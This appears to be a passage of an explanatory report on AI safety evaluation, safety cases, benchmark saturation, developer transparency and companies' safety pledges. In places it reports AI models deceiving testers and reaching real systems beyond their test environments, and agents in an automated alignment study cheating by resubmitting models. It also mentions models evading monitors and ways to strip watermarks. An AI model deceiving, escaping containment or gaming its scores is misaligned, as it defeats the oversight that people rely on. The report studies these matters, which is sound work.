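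People disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that claim. The configuration error explains how Claude reached real systems, and Claude's instructions had told it that everything was simulated. Neither point applies to the AISI tests, where internet access was intentional. Anthropic argued that those tests were unusually permissive, with safeguards removed and no specific limits on how the models could use the internet. This is a reason not to expect the same rate from released products, but it doesn't explain away the deception.

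OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also paused many other training and testing jobs until it could move them to stricter environments. Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. These changes make testing safer but make some tests less realistic, since many customers will connect the same models to the internet.

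### Arguing from all the evidence

No single test can establish that a model is safe, so some researchers and developers want to combine the evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

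A safety case consists of a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each smaller claim. For example, a developer might claim that training a model will not harm outsiders. It could support this with evidence that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that the model couldn't reach the internet if it did, and that a monitor would stop it if it got out. A reviewer can then challenge each part.

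This structure can support much stronger claims than testing the whole system at once. Suppose each of the three protections fails 1% of the time, a rate that 300 trials without a failure could support. If the failures are independent, all three would fail together once in a million trials. But the failures may well not be independent, since a model capable of breaking out of its environment may also be good at evading the monitor. If one cause defeats all three protections, the combined failure rate is 1%, which is 10,000 times higher. The case therefore depends on evidence about how the protections fail together, which testing each one separately doesn't provide.

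On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three pillars: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Among other things, OpenAI recommends:

- removing training tasks that reward a model for cheating;
- tracking how often models recognise tests, with set levels at which training must stop;
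- having its strongest models attack the test environments to find gaps;
- storing records of what models do in a form that nobody can alter;
- monitoring models live for misaligned actions, with an alert system that can call in a member of staff and automatically pause the run before any harm results.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not what staff or customers do with a finished model.

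OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and no longer relies on isolation alone. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI's own bodies carry out the oversight. METR's review of Claude Opus 4 better shows how outsiders can test a safety argument, because METR accepted the conclusion while identifying a gap in the evidence.

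### How safety tests answer the four questions

Evaluators have the clearest target when they name a particular harm. They can test whether a model helps a novice produce a virus, and experts can describe a good response to someone in crisis. "Safe" alone is too broad to test, because a model could pass both of these tests and still break into a company's systems.

Some kinds of safety test measure real risk better than others. Written biology tests predicted little about what novices could do in a laboratory, and refusals in chat were a poor guide to what models would do when using tools. Uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, come closer to measuring the harm, but the best one was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. The weaknesses that red-teaming finds are usually real. In tests of behaviour, models recognising that they are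 being tested is an unsolved problem, since researchers can't be sure how often it happens.

Developers have safety thresholds, but few are defined as test results that an outsider could check. On November 30, OpenAI proposed that the industry's first shared threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts text, as one of the common benchmarks. Perplexity could help determine when a developer has to prove that its monitoring works, but other tests would have to provide the proof.

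Automated tests can keep up with new models, and developers can run thousands of trials before each release. For the most serious harms, however, these tests leave developers unable to determine whether a model is safe. Laboratory trials might resolve that uncertainty, but they take months, and by then the developer may have a more capable model to assess.

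## Whether the methods keep pace with the models

Most responsible AI methods take less time than a laboratory trial. Whether they keep pace with the models depends on the measure: how long a test stays hard enough to be useful, how old a study's models are when the results appear, how much developers report, or how much research goes into the methods.

### How quickly tests wear out

A test wears out when the leading models do so well that it can no longer tell them apart. This happened in 2026 to the best-known measure of AI ability, METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR gives each model more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the chance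 of success on a task that takes a person time t is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
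| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, and said measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

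Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that models have exhausted METR's tasks only at a 50% success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, as four hours. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, the logistic curve through those two points has a slope b of 1 and would put its 95% horizon at about 50 minutes. The tasks could therefore still distinguish models by how reliably they do shorter work, which matters more to someone who wants to leave a model unattended.

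METR extended its measurements on November 20 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would have tripled in the six months between METR's warning and its update.

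Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025 and declared it saturated about 14 months later. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the problems at launch. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Epoch had released a corrected version of the tier only three months earlier, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. By contrast, American insurers used their oldest crash test for 27 years before first revising it.

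Safety tests also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach the maximum, as most recent models' scores do on HELM Safety. Passing every item might mean that a model is safe, or that the test is too easy to reveal its faults. This makes a perfect score harder to interpret than one on a mathematics test, which at least shows that the model can do that mathematics, provided it hasn't seen the answers.

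METR's horizons may also exaggerate how fast models improve at ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the small, unrepresentative group of people whose working times set the scale. It also points out, as METR does, that the tasks are unrealistic because software scores them automatically and none involves working with other agents. Naam compares the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI use inside their companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's data, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes in Google's. Estimates derived from METR's chart are more than 30 times as long.

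If Naam is right, responsible AI methods have more time to catch up than the chart suggests. His point is less reassuring for abilities such as breaking into computer systems, because success is easy to check automatically and the work is more like METR's tasks than like an ordinary research project.

### How old a study is when it appears

The biology trial took about eight months: two in the laboratory, up to August 2025, and six more until publication in February 2026. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, a study that takes t months describes models whose task length is this fraction of the current one:

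2^(−t/d)

If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a study that takes eight months to publish describes models that can complete tasks a quarter as long as current models can. With the newer estimate of 3.6 months, the fraction is about a fifth. To keep it to at least half, researchers would have to run the experiment, analyse the results and publish them within about four months.

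METR's estimates rose even faster than this during the trial's six months of analysis and publication. GPT-5 had a horizon of about three hours in August 2025. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached about six, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February, though the last estimate is very uncertain. At least two models had taken the lead on METR's chart by the month the paper appeared. However, a model that can do software tasks four times as long won't necessarily help a novice four times as much in a laboratory. It would take another trial to find out whether the newer models would have raised success rates a lot or hardly at all.

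As models improve, a study's design can also become outdated. To study how much AI speeds up software developers, METR has measured how long their tasks take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes the time spent on each task harder to interpret. METR is changing the design and looking at alternatives, such as automatically analysing transcripts of agents' work.

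One of METR's newer measures should stay useful for longer as models improve, because it has no maximum score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI would achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR first applied the measure to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and that the six AI models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The estimate of human spending is very uncertain, partly because contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

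### What developers report

Stanford HAI compares the results developers published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of the 63 possible results for general ability and five of the 63 for safety and responsible AI. Six of the seven models had at least some ability results, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks.

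A developer may have tested its model even where a cell is empty. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal evaluations and red-teaming, but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Some of the missing results might also have been of little use. BBQ, one of the nine responsible AI benchmarks, is an abstract bias test, and such tests can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in realistic tasks. A developer that skipped BBQ and ran a realistic hiring test might have learned more about its model. But an employer choosing between two models could use that result only if the developer published it, and could compare the models only if both developers had run the same test.

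The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Its researchers check each developer against 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals how much computing power it used and whether outsiders could reproduce its risk evaluations. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025 (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

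Changes in the index explain part of both the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025. In 2024, its researchers began asking companies for reports, in which the companies disclosed information they had not published before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Those four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

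Other evidence suggests that companies did become less open. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Most developers disclose that they evaluate risks, but often give too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company in the 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't rule out that a model scored well because the answers were in its training data.

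### How much research there is

Stanford HAI uses keywords to count responsible AI papers at six leading AI conferences. The total rose by 19%, from 1,278 in 2024 to 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic, with 641 papers, up 23%. Fairness and bias grew by 13% to 462, and transparency and explainability by 14% to 405. Some papers count under more than one topic.

At the four general conferences in the group, however, responsible AI made up only about 8% of accepted papers, roughly the same share as in 2019. By this measure, research on responsible AI has grown about as fast as the rest of the research at these conferences.

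The number of papers is a poor guide to how mature the methods are. A hundred papers proposing new fairness metrics would raise the count without helping a lender choose one. The count also leaves out companies' unpublished work, which could change the comparison in either direction.

### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near-harm from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. This rise is weak evidence that methods are falling further behind, because more people now use AI and journalists pay more attention to its failures. If AI use had doubled over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen by about 22%.

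The number also depends heavily on how the reports are collected. Editors review submissions to the database by hand, and its coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an automated monitor that searches news in many languages and found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Both sources show a sharp increase, but in McKinsey's survey the share of companies reporting any incident did not change.

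Many incidents have little to do with immature methods. Stanford HAI describes fraudsters who used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans that they were in a relationship with him. Better bias tests for chatbots would not have prevented this fraud. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler after an update in which the company chose to relax its existing safety filters. To find out whether the gap is widening, researchers would need the rate of incidents that companies could not have prevented with existing methods, and neither database provides it.

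### Where methods have improved

Stanford HAI considers factuality one area where evaluation is maturing. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, asks 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and mathematics. Models gain points for correct answers, lose points for wrong ones, and aren't penalized for declining to answer. A model that knows less but is safer to rely on can therefore score higher. For example, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest scores 0, while one that gets 40 right and admits that it doesn't know the other 60 scores 40.

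This test has a clearly defined target and still separates models well. Across 26 models, hallucination rates ranged from 22% to 94%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model didn't answer correctly, so a model with a high rate usually guesses when it doesn't know. There is still no agreed passing score, and good factual knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement about a user's mistakes. On another test, KaBLE, newer models handled false beliefs correctly 95% of the time when the user attributed them to someone else, but only 62.6% when the user stated them in the first person.

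Filters against misuse have also improved. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate AI models to screen users' requests to Claude and its answers. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, the filters cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%. A persistent attacker might still get through, but developers can measure the improvement and repeat the test on each new model.

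### Automated alignment research

AI might also help researchers improve the methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this by using agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, social bias, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

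For each behaviour, the process worked as follows:

1. Other agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five research agents, working in parallel, each proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying a stronger model.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
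5. A separate program scored the model, and the agents shared the results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each new method by the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's result from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1 closed half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which favours even improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another would score 30%, rather than the 50% an ordinary average would give. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

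For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly did well when another AI probed the model over several turns of conversation. But a large gap could remain. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours for which the researchers had submitted ideas. But each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, but see the result as evidence that agents can produce many promising methods for people to refine.

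The study also included a test on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, close to the released version's 72%. This took about 60 hours and only 2,400 training examples. But the score covered the same ten behaviours the training data was meant to improve, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as well aligned overall as the released version.

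A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

The agents' biggest limitation is that they need good tests to work towards. When they optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and others appear only during days of independent work, which slows every experiment on them. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

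AI has so far been less help in creating tests. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. Current models may therefore speed up work on a problem such as sycophancy, for which people have already built several tests, but do little to settle what a fair or safe general-purpose model would be.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research without clear tests could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then be confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't, even if the agents doing the research weren't trying to sabotage the work.

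Automation is also speeding up work on capabilities. METR studied this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

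Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Chen and colleagues say it is hard to measure whether automation is speeding up progress on alignment at all.

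## Public pledges made ahead of methods, and what became of them

AI companies have often made public promises before anyone had the methods to keep or check them. Some promised a technical result, such as reliable marks on AI-generated images. Others promised to solve a research problem by a certain year, to publish a document, or to set up internal controls. The outcomes differ, partly because some of these promises need a new method and others need only a management decision.

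### A promise to mark AI-generated content

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The administration said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it wanted companies to act immediately while it worked on regulation.

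In one commitment, companies promised to develop "robust" ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, and tools for checking whether a particular item came from their own systems. The commitment left out text. It also covered only systems that a company introduced after developing its marking method, so a company without a method could release an image generator without breaking the commitment.

Nobody had settled what "robust" meant. The commitment didn't specify how much cropping or compression a mark had to survive, or how often a detector could be wrong. This left open the third of the four questions, whether there is a result that counts as good enough.

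One of the two main ways companies mark content is with a provenance label, a record attached to the file of which tool made it. The tool signs the record cryptographically so that anyone can detect tampering. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A valid label is good evidence of where an image came from, but a screenshot of the image does not include the label, and many websites remove labels when users upload files.

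A watermark is part of the sound or picture itself. The generator makes small changes that people can't see or hear, and a detector checks for the pattern they form. Google's SynthID works this way.

The detector needs a cut-off. Suppose a watermark consists of 32 bits hidden in an image (an invented example). An unmarked image matches each bit by chance half the time, so it matches all 32 about once in 4.3 billion images. But editing can flip some of the bits in a marked image, and a detector that insists on a perfect match will miss it. If the detector accepts up to four wrong bits, the chance of a false alarm is:

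P(false alarm) = [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3) + C(32,4)] / 2³² = 41,449 / 4,294,967,296

Here C(32,k) is the number of ways to get exactly k of the 32 bits wrong. The result is about 1 in 104,000. A website that checked 100 million unmarked images a day would wrongly flag nearly 1,000 of them. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number but miss more edited images. A company could call the detector robust at either cut-off.

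Adding noise to an image and having another AI model redraw it will also often destroy a watermark while leaving the picture looking much the same. People who run an open model on their own computers may be able to switch off the marking. With current methods, a company can usually recognise its own content if nobody has tried hard to disguise it. The absence of a mark doesn't show that a person made the image, since it might have come from a different company's model.

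### Scoring all eight commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies had kept their word. They worked as follows:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the commitments.
2. They searched for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
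3. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. A company earned a point only if its documents were sufficient to show that it had done what the indicator required.
4. The whole team discussed any disagreements and settled on a final score.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

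| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model files against theft | 17% |

The 92% average includes the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and got the points because the commitment didn't apply to them. The other eight averaged about 84%, with Apple at zero. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of C2PA. These scores are still high, but they reflect what companies had documented. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the marks survived when images were edited.

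The study's summary gives 17% for protecting model files, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure fits the other results. Eleven companies scored zero, three earned two of the three available points, and the remaining two can have earned only one each, for a total of eight points out of 48, or 17%. A low score here may also reflect caution, because a company that described its defences in detail could help a thief. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything.

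All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to a suitable forum for sharing information, because they had all joined a consortium run by the US government. Membership is easy to document, but it doesn't show whether members tell each other anything useful. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave its AI Safety Institute access to their models.

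The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, and the study identifies the vague wording of the commitments as a main cause. For example, companies had promised to protect children. Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, but another reader could reasonably have refused it because encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the company from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

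The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Since both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

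### OpenAI's four-year plan for superintelligence

In the same month as the first White House commitments, OpenAI announced the much harder goal of solving, within four years, the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It set up a team called Superalignment under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and pledged to the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured to date.

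The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it with large amounts of computing power. This required training methods that would work even when people couldn't judge a model's answers. The team would also look for problems in the model's behaviour and internal workings, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them.

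When OpenAI made its pledge, researchers had no agreed definition of an aligned superintelligence and no measure of alignment that they could trust at that level. Such systems didn't exist, so nobody could test a method on them. OpenAI said that its evidence of success would have to convince the machine learning and safety community, which put the judgement at least partly outside the company, but it didn't specify what evidence would be enough.

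In December 2023, the team published an experiment on a simpler version of the problem. People supervising a superintelligence would be less capable than the system they were supervising, so the researchers had a weak model supervise a stronger one. A model at the level of GPT-2 labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and GPT-4 learned from those labels. The researchers then measured how much of the performance gap GPT-4 recovered:

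Gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or two thirds of the gap. GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when training included an extra technique that reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which answers people would prefer.

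The experiment was real progress because it gave researchers something to measure. However, GPT-2's mistakes may differ from those people would make when judging a superintelligence, and GPT-4 had no evident incentive to exploit them.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded their team ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power, and people familiar with its work told journalists that it had never received the promised 20%. OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups and continued to do alignment research. The four-year deadline it set for the team's goal is July 2027.

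OpenAI could keep its promise of computing power without any advance in alignment. The 20% applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the promise was smaller than it might sound. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and later had 500, it owed the team 20 units, or 4% of the later total. An accountant inside the company could easily have checked whether it kept the promise, but outsiders couldn't, because OpenAI published neither the total nor the team's share.

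### Anthropic's interpretability goal for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei set the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He argued that researchers needed to understand how AI models work internally before the models became extremely powerful, which he thought could happen as early as 2026 or 2027.

Researchers can't tell whether a tool finds "most" problems unless they know how many there are. They can get around this by planting problems themselves. If a tool finds 18 of 20 planted problems, its detection rate is 90% for problems of that kind. The rate for problems that arise naturally could be far lower, since researchers can plant only the kinds they have thought of.

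Anthropic had published an experiment of this type a month before the essay. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data. This supports Amodei's view that access to a model's internals is useful, but the successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. The experiment also tested only one planted problem.

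Anthropic has since used interpretability to help assess new models before releasing them. Researchers also have newer tools, such as the Jacobian lens, but the evidence on how much any of them reveals is still mixed. No developer has published a detection rate that would show whether Amodei's goal has been met, and "by 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of that year. Unless Anthropic specifies a set of problems and a passing score, people will probably disagree about whether it met the goal.

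Even successful interpretability methods might not be enough. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reports that its reviewers questioned the reliance on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". A developer that finds a dangerous tendency in its model still has to remove it or decide not to use the model.

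### The thresholds promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

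Most of the leading American developers published a framework, which they could do without a new method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, close to the deadline. xAI produced only a draft in time for the summit. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

By the end of 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signatories. The Future of Life Institute found that the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name Zhipu, still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. It also urged the French company Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. DeepSeek and Alibaba lacked full frameworks too, but neither had signed, so they had not broken this promise.

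Setting a usable threshold is much harder than publishing a document. In its first framework, Meta set its most serious threshold at a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. A test can measure how much a model helps with one step of such a plan, but it can't easily prove that the plan would be impossible without the model. Two careful evaluators could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

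xAI included numbers in its framework of August 2025. One was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can check this, which answers the question about what counts as good enough. But a model that lied on 49% of the test questions would pass, and it isn't clear what that score would reveal about the risk of losing control of a powerful system. The number makes the threshold easy to test without making it a good measure of the danger.

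The Future of Life Institute recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta adopt measurable thresholds, and finds the same weakness in the frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI. It criticises xAI for having no procedure that links a breached threshold to a decision about release. A signatory can therefore meet the Seoul commitment to publish thresholds without making clear when it would have to stop.

### The 2026 Accord and its deadlines

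On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This is mainly a promise about internal controls. Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
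- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The controls should also prevent models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

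Trump called the agreement "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*), but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The agreement also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

Critics and signatories disagree about how much the companies promised. A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the wording is noncommittal. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" introduce the four layers, and they use "will" only when they agree to hold regular meetings. However, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed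 by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later sentence saying that their companies "are committed to doing this", which is a promise, though it could have been worded more firmly. The larger problem, which Wheeler (2026) identifies in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, is that companies can decide for themselves how far their oversight extends.

The Accord may also have changed little. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, its four commitments don't appear to go much further than existing ones, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had recently promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The newsletter suggests the regular meetings could matter more. Amodei had wanted developers to coordinate on the pace of AI progress but worried that this could break competition law. If the government's support for the meetings protects companies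 from claims under that law, they could agree on standards that no company would adopt alone. It is uncertain whether the Accord does so, and four developers have already been sued for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set dates, which the broadcaster CNA reports from a White House statement:

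| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The auditor comes a month before the standards. Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but a company without standards may not have clearly stated what it intends. An auditor could record which controls exist, but would have little basis for calling them adequate.

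The order may do no harm if the auditor spends January learning how the company works and begins its assessment in February. The auditor could even help draft the standards, since it may know what other companies do, but it would then be checking controls against rules it had helped write. The board committee has less room for delay. If it meets by the deadline and the company finishes its standards on the last day, the committee will have almost no record of compliance to review.

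The government's own analysis might come after the companies' standards, which are due on January 31, 2027. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, and according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it is to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. If that period began with the announcement, it ends on February 1.

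### Comparing the companies

The *AI Safety Index* gives a broader view of how companies behave after making such promises. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to June 3, using public sources and a survey that five of the nine answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best and could weight the indicators as they chose. The overall score is the average of the domain scores.

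| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI's grade has fallen from C+ to C since the previous edition, but its score is only 0.02 below the C+ boundary.

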